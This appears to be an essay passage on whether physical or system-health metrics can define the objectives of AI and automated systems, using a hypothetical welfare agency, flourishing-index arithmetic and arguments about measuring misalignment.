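Suppose a welfare agency gets 10,000 applications a month. In 1,000 of them, the applicant's address doesn't match official records, often because the person lives in shared housing. Of these applicants, 800 are entitled to benefits. The agency's software decides the other 9,000 cases correctly for £2 each and passes the mismatches to staff, who decide them correctly for £40 each. To save money, the agency then sets the software to reject every mismatch.

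Staff used to receive 50 mismatches each working day and could handle 60, so after a one-day outage they needed five days to clear the backlog. The software clears it the same day.

| | Staff check mismatches | Software rejects mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Monthly cost | £58,000 | £20,000 |
| Recovery from a one-day outage | 5 days | Same day |
| Entitled people turned away each month | 0 | 800 |

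Without the last row, the change looks like a clear improvement. Costs may fall further as people in shared housing learn that applying is pointless, and the arrangement could last for years. The University of Minnesota's *The Term 'Resilience' Is Everywhere* gives persistent poverty as an example of a state that is both resilient and undesirable.

A defender of system health could reply that the agency should have counted the applicants as part of the system. It would then also measure evictions and hospital visits, which would probably reveal the harm. Those metrics would be much better, but physics does not determine where a welfare system ends. The applicants belong in the system because the agency is supposed to help them, so the choice of boundary relies on the kind of objective that the measurements were meant to replace. Even a wider boundary may not be enough, because a country can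 remain stable while a small group lacks basic necessities.

### Looking for the aim in nature

More ambitious versions of the argument would derive the objective itself from facts. One is an untested proposal from an online forum to measure valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. On this view, evolution gave animals rough guides, such as a taste for sugar, that worked until food became plentiful. Data on people's preferences can go out of date in the same way. An instrument that detected valence directly would keep working in unfamiliar situations, because people in them still feel good or bad.

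No instrument yet measures valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Researchers would have to calibrate one against what people say and do, the measures it was meant to replace. The best reply is that thermometers began this way too, and people could come to trust a valence meter as they came to trust thermometers. That depends on valence being a real physical property, which the proposal leaves open. Even a perfect meter could replace the designer's objective only for hedonists, who judge a life by its pleasure and suffering, and they would still have to decide how to weigh one person's misery against mild pleasure for thousands.

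Another forum proposal, also untested, treats human flourishing as a matter of fact. Preferences are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, and satisfying them can harm people. Health, close relationships and meaningful work are good for humans because of the kind of beings humans are, just as a heart that cannot pump blood is defective whatever anyone prefers. One objection is that living things have many overlapping functions. Bones, for example, support the body, make blood cells and store calcium. Knowing what is good for people also doesn't determine how to trade one good against another, such as a better job against living near family.

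Facts can narrow the choice of objective without settling every trade-off. Evidence that isolation damages people's health, for instance, counts against any definition of flourishing that ignores relationships. Such evidence is a good reason not to treat "wellbeing" as whatever a designer says it is, but it will leave several reasonable definitions.

*AI Alignment via Physics*, an online monograph, makes the most sweeping claim. It starts from four trade-offs that any goal-directed system supposedly faces:

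- saving energy or growing
- acting as individuals or as a group
- relying on old models or gathering fresh data
- coordinating from the bottom up or from the top down

The monograph argues that both extremes of each trade-off are unstable, so a lasting system needs a balance in each. It names the four balances Fecundity, Synergy, Integrity and Harmony, and proposes that AI should aim at these instead of human preferences.

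However, the derivation applies only to systems whose purpose is "Aliveness", which means sustaining complexity, consciousness and creative possibility over long periods. Physics might show what such a system needs, but not that it should have that purpose. The conditions for lasting may matter to everyone, because almost any goal requires a system that lasts, but they would also help a harmful system last. The monograph itself describes its applications to AI as untested and says that nobody knows how to measure qualities such as Harmony unambiguously. It also says that an AI with these aims would protect humans only conditionally.

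### Refuting a claim without supplying the aim

A more modest position is that physical metrics can disprove a claim about a system but cannot determine what the system is for. Lackey (2008), in *What Is a Healthy Ecosystem?*, explains that a malarial swamp, or the rice paddy that replaces it, is healthy only in terms of someone's goals. But once society has chosen a goal, scientists can determine how close the land is to it.

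In the smart thermostat trials, for example, household meters provided evidence against the predicted savings but did not show whether saving energy matters more than a warm house. Similarly, suppose the welfare agency claims that its software pays nearly everyone who is entitled. If an auditor rechecks 100 rejected mismatches and finds that 80 were entitled, that is strong evidence against the claim. But if the agency claims only to make cheap and reliable decisions, the same finding does not contradict it. Designers therefore have to say in advance what their objective implies and which measurement would count against it. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a system can pass the chosen test and still fail in a way that nobody measured.

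*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that harmful outcomes alone do not establish that a system was misaligned, meaning that the system did not act on the intended goals or values. If every harm counts as misalignment, then misalignment can explain any failure, and nobody can test that explanation. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging the outcome.

This is a sound objection to inferring a system's aims from its results. If another driver hits a stationary driverless car, the crash is not evidence of the car's objective. But the objection matters less for claims about outcomes. A company that promises fewer injuries per mile than human drivers has broken its promise if a fair comparison shows more, whatever the cause. It can address the question of timing by setting a follow-up date before launch.

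### Can anyone measure degrees of misalignment?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, "measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle". The reasoning is roughly this:

1. To measure how far a system falls short of its true objective, people need a formal statement of that objective.
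2. Designers use proxies because they can rarely write such a statement for a complex goal.
3. If they had a reliable measure of the gap between the proxy and the goal, they could use it to design a better proxy.
4. They have no such measure, so benchmarks of alignment for complex goals are circular.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a measure that detects a gap can also be used to close it. Some good measures are useless for training. Deaths may be too rare to learn from, and results from a questionnaire given a year later arrive too late. Other measures are reliable only until developers optimise for them. People can also detect a gap without fully specifying the goal. Nobody had a complete formula for health need, but researchers who examined the hospital algorithm used blood tests to find the direction of its error and part of the error's size.

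LaCroix's argument against a single figure for overall misalignment is stronger. Calculating one would require weighing different goals and different people's interests against each other. The welfare software, for example, is good for the agency's budget but very bad for people in shared housing. LaCroix therefore recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. The argument is also compatible with easier cases, such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, where the goal is narrow and few people have conflicting interests in it.

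*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to test a system without writing down its true objective. Developers would use a family of proxies, each with its own data, error measure and limit on acceptable error. They would train the system on some of the proxies and then test it on the rest. For a self-driving car that should drive "safely and comfortably", they might train on collisions and hard braking, then test on passengers' reports of motion sickness. Few such reports would suggest that the car had learned more than how to avoid collisions and hard braking.

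This answers part of LaCroix's argument, but someone still has to choose the family of proxies. If none of them concerns applicants with mismatched addresses, the welfare software will pass.

### What a flourishing index hides

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose combining six dimensions of wellbeing into one index: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Each dimension has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They define the "return on flourishing" as the change in the index divided by the resources spent. They have not calibrated the weights or tested the index in a field trial.

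Suppose a community scores 60 on each of six dimensions of wellbeing before it adopts an AI system. Afterwards, physical and emotional wellbeing have risen to 70 and financial wellbeing to 90, but relational wellbeing has fallen to 20. The other two dimensions have not changed.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 61.7 |
| Relationships 0.30, finances 0.10, all others 0.15 | 60 | 54.0 |
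| Geometric mean (multiply the six scores and take the sixth root) | 60 | 56.3 |

Every row uses the same measurements, but the system appears to help under one method and harm under the other two. Someone who saw only the 61.7 figure would not know that relationships had collapsed.

A geometric mean penalises very low scores, which is why the Flourishing AI Benchmark uses one, according to Ruan and colleagues. Researchers have used the benchmark to evaluate 28 models on seven dimensions. However, a geometric mean still lets gains offset losses, since doubling one score cancels out halving another.

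Units can also change the ranking. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an index meaningful only if its ranking does not depend on the units of measurement. Suppose one town has an average income of £30,000 and a life expectancy of 80, and another has £30,100 and 60. If an analyst adds the two numbers, the second town ranks higher. If the analyst records income in thousands of pounds, the first town does. Costanza's formula avoids this problem because it multiplies the numbers. Multiplying does not help with questionnaire scores that have no natural zero. Scores of 1 and 9 have a lower product than scores of 2 and 5 (9 against 10). If the researcher numbers the answers from 1 instead of 0, the pairs become 2 and 10, and 3 and 6, and the first pair now has the higher product (20 against 18).

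Averaging over people hides losses too. If the welfare agency's faster decisions raise flourishing by 1 point for 9,200 applicants, and wrongful rejections lower it by 10 points for the other 800, the average still rises by 0.12 points.

Ruan and colleagues know about these problems and would require more than a positive total for approval. No dimension could fall below an agreed minimum, no affected group could suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result would have to hold up under other reasonable weights. In their hypothetical example, a company's AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it. These rules improve on a single total, but they protect only the groups that somebody thought to list. If the welfare agency compares applicants by age and sex, it may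 miss losses among people in shared housing.

### Who chooses the outcome?

Someone has to choose the weights, the minimum levels and the list of groups. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to take part, so that the organisation deploying the system does not decide alone. But it is often unclear who should count. Lackey asks whether decisions about a national forest belong to the people who live beside it or to all citizens, since everyone owns the forest but its neighbours feel the effects most.

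People may agree on a fair procedure more easily than on values. LaCroix thinks such a procedure can reduce conflict over who decides, but it does not fix a bad proxy or give people the information they need to oversee a system. Those with more expertise and better access to data will also tend to have more influence. The philosopher Jamieson made a related point in 1995, when he dismissed ecosystem health as a form of scientism and argued that environmental problems lie largely in institutions of governance and systems of value.

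A fair procedure could require the welfare agency to publish its chosen outcomes and minimum levels before launch and let claimants' organisations add to them. The agency would also have to give those organisations enough data to check the results. An organisation that works with people in shared housing would probably ask for a count of wrongful rejections, which the agency otherwise has little reason to collect.
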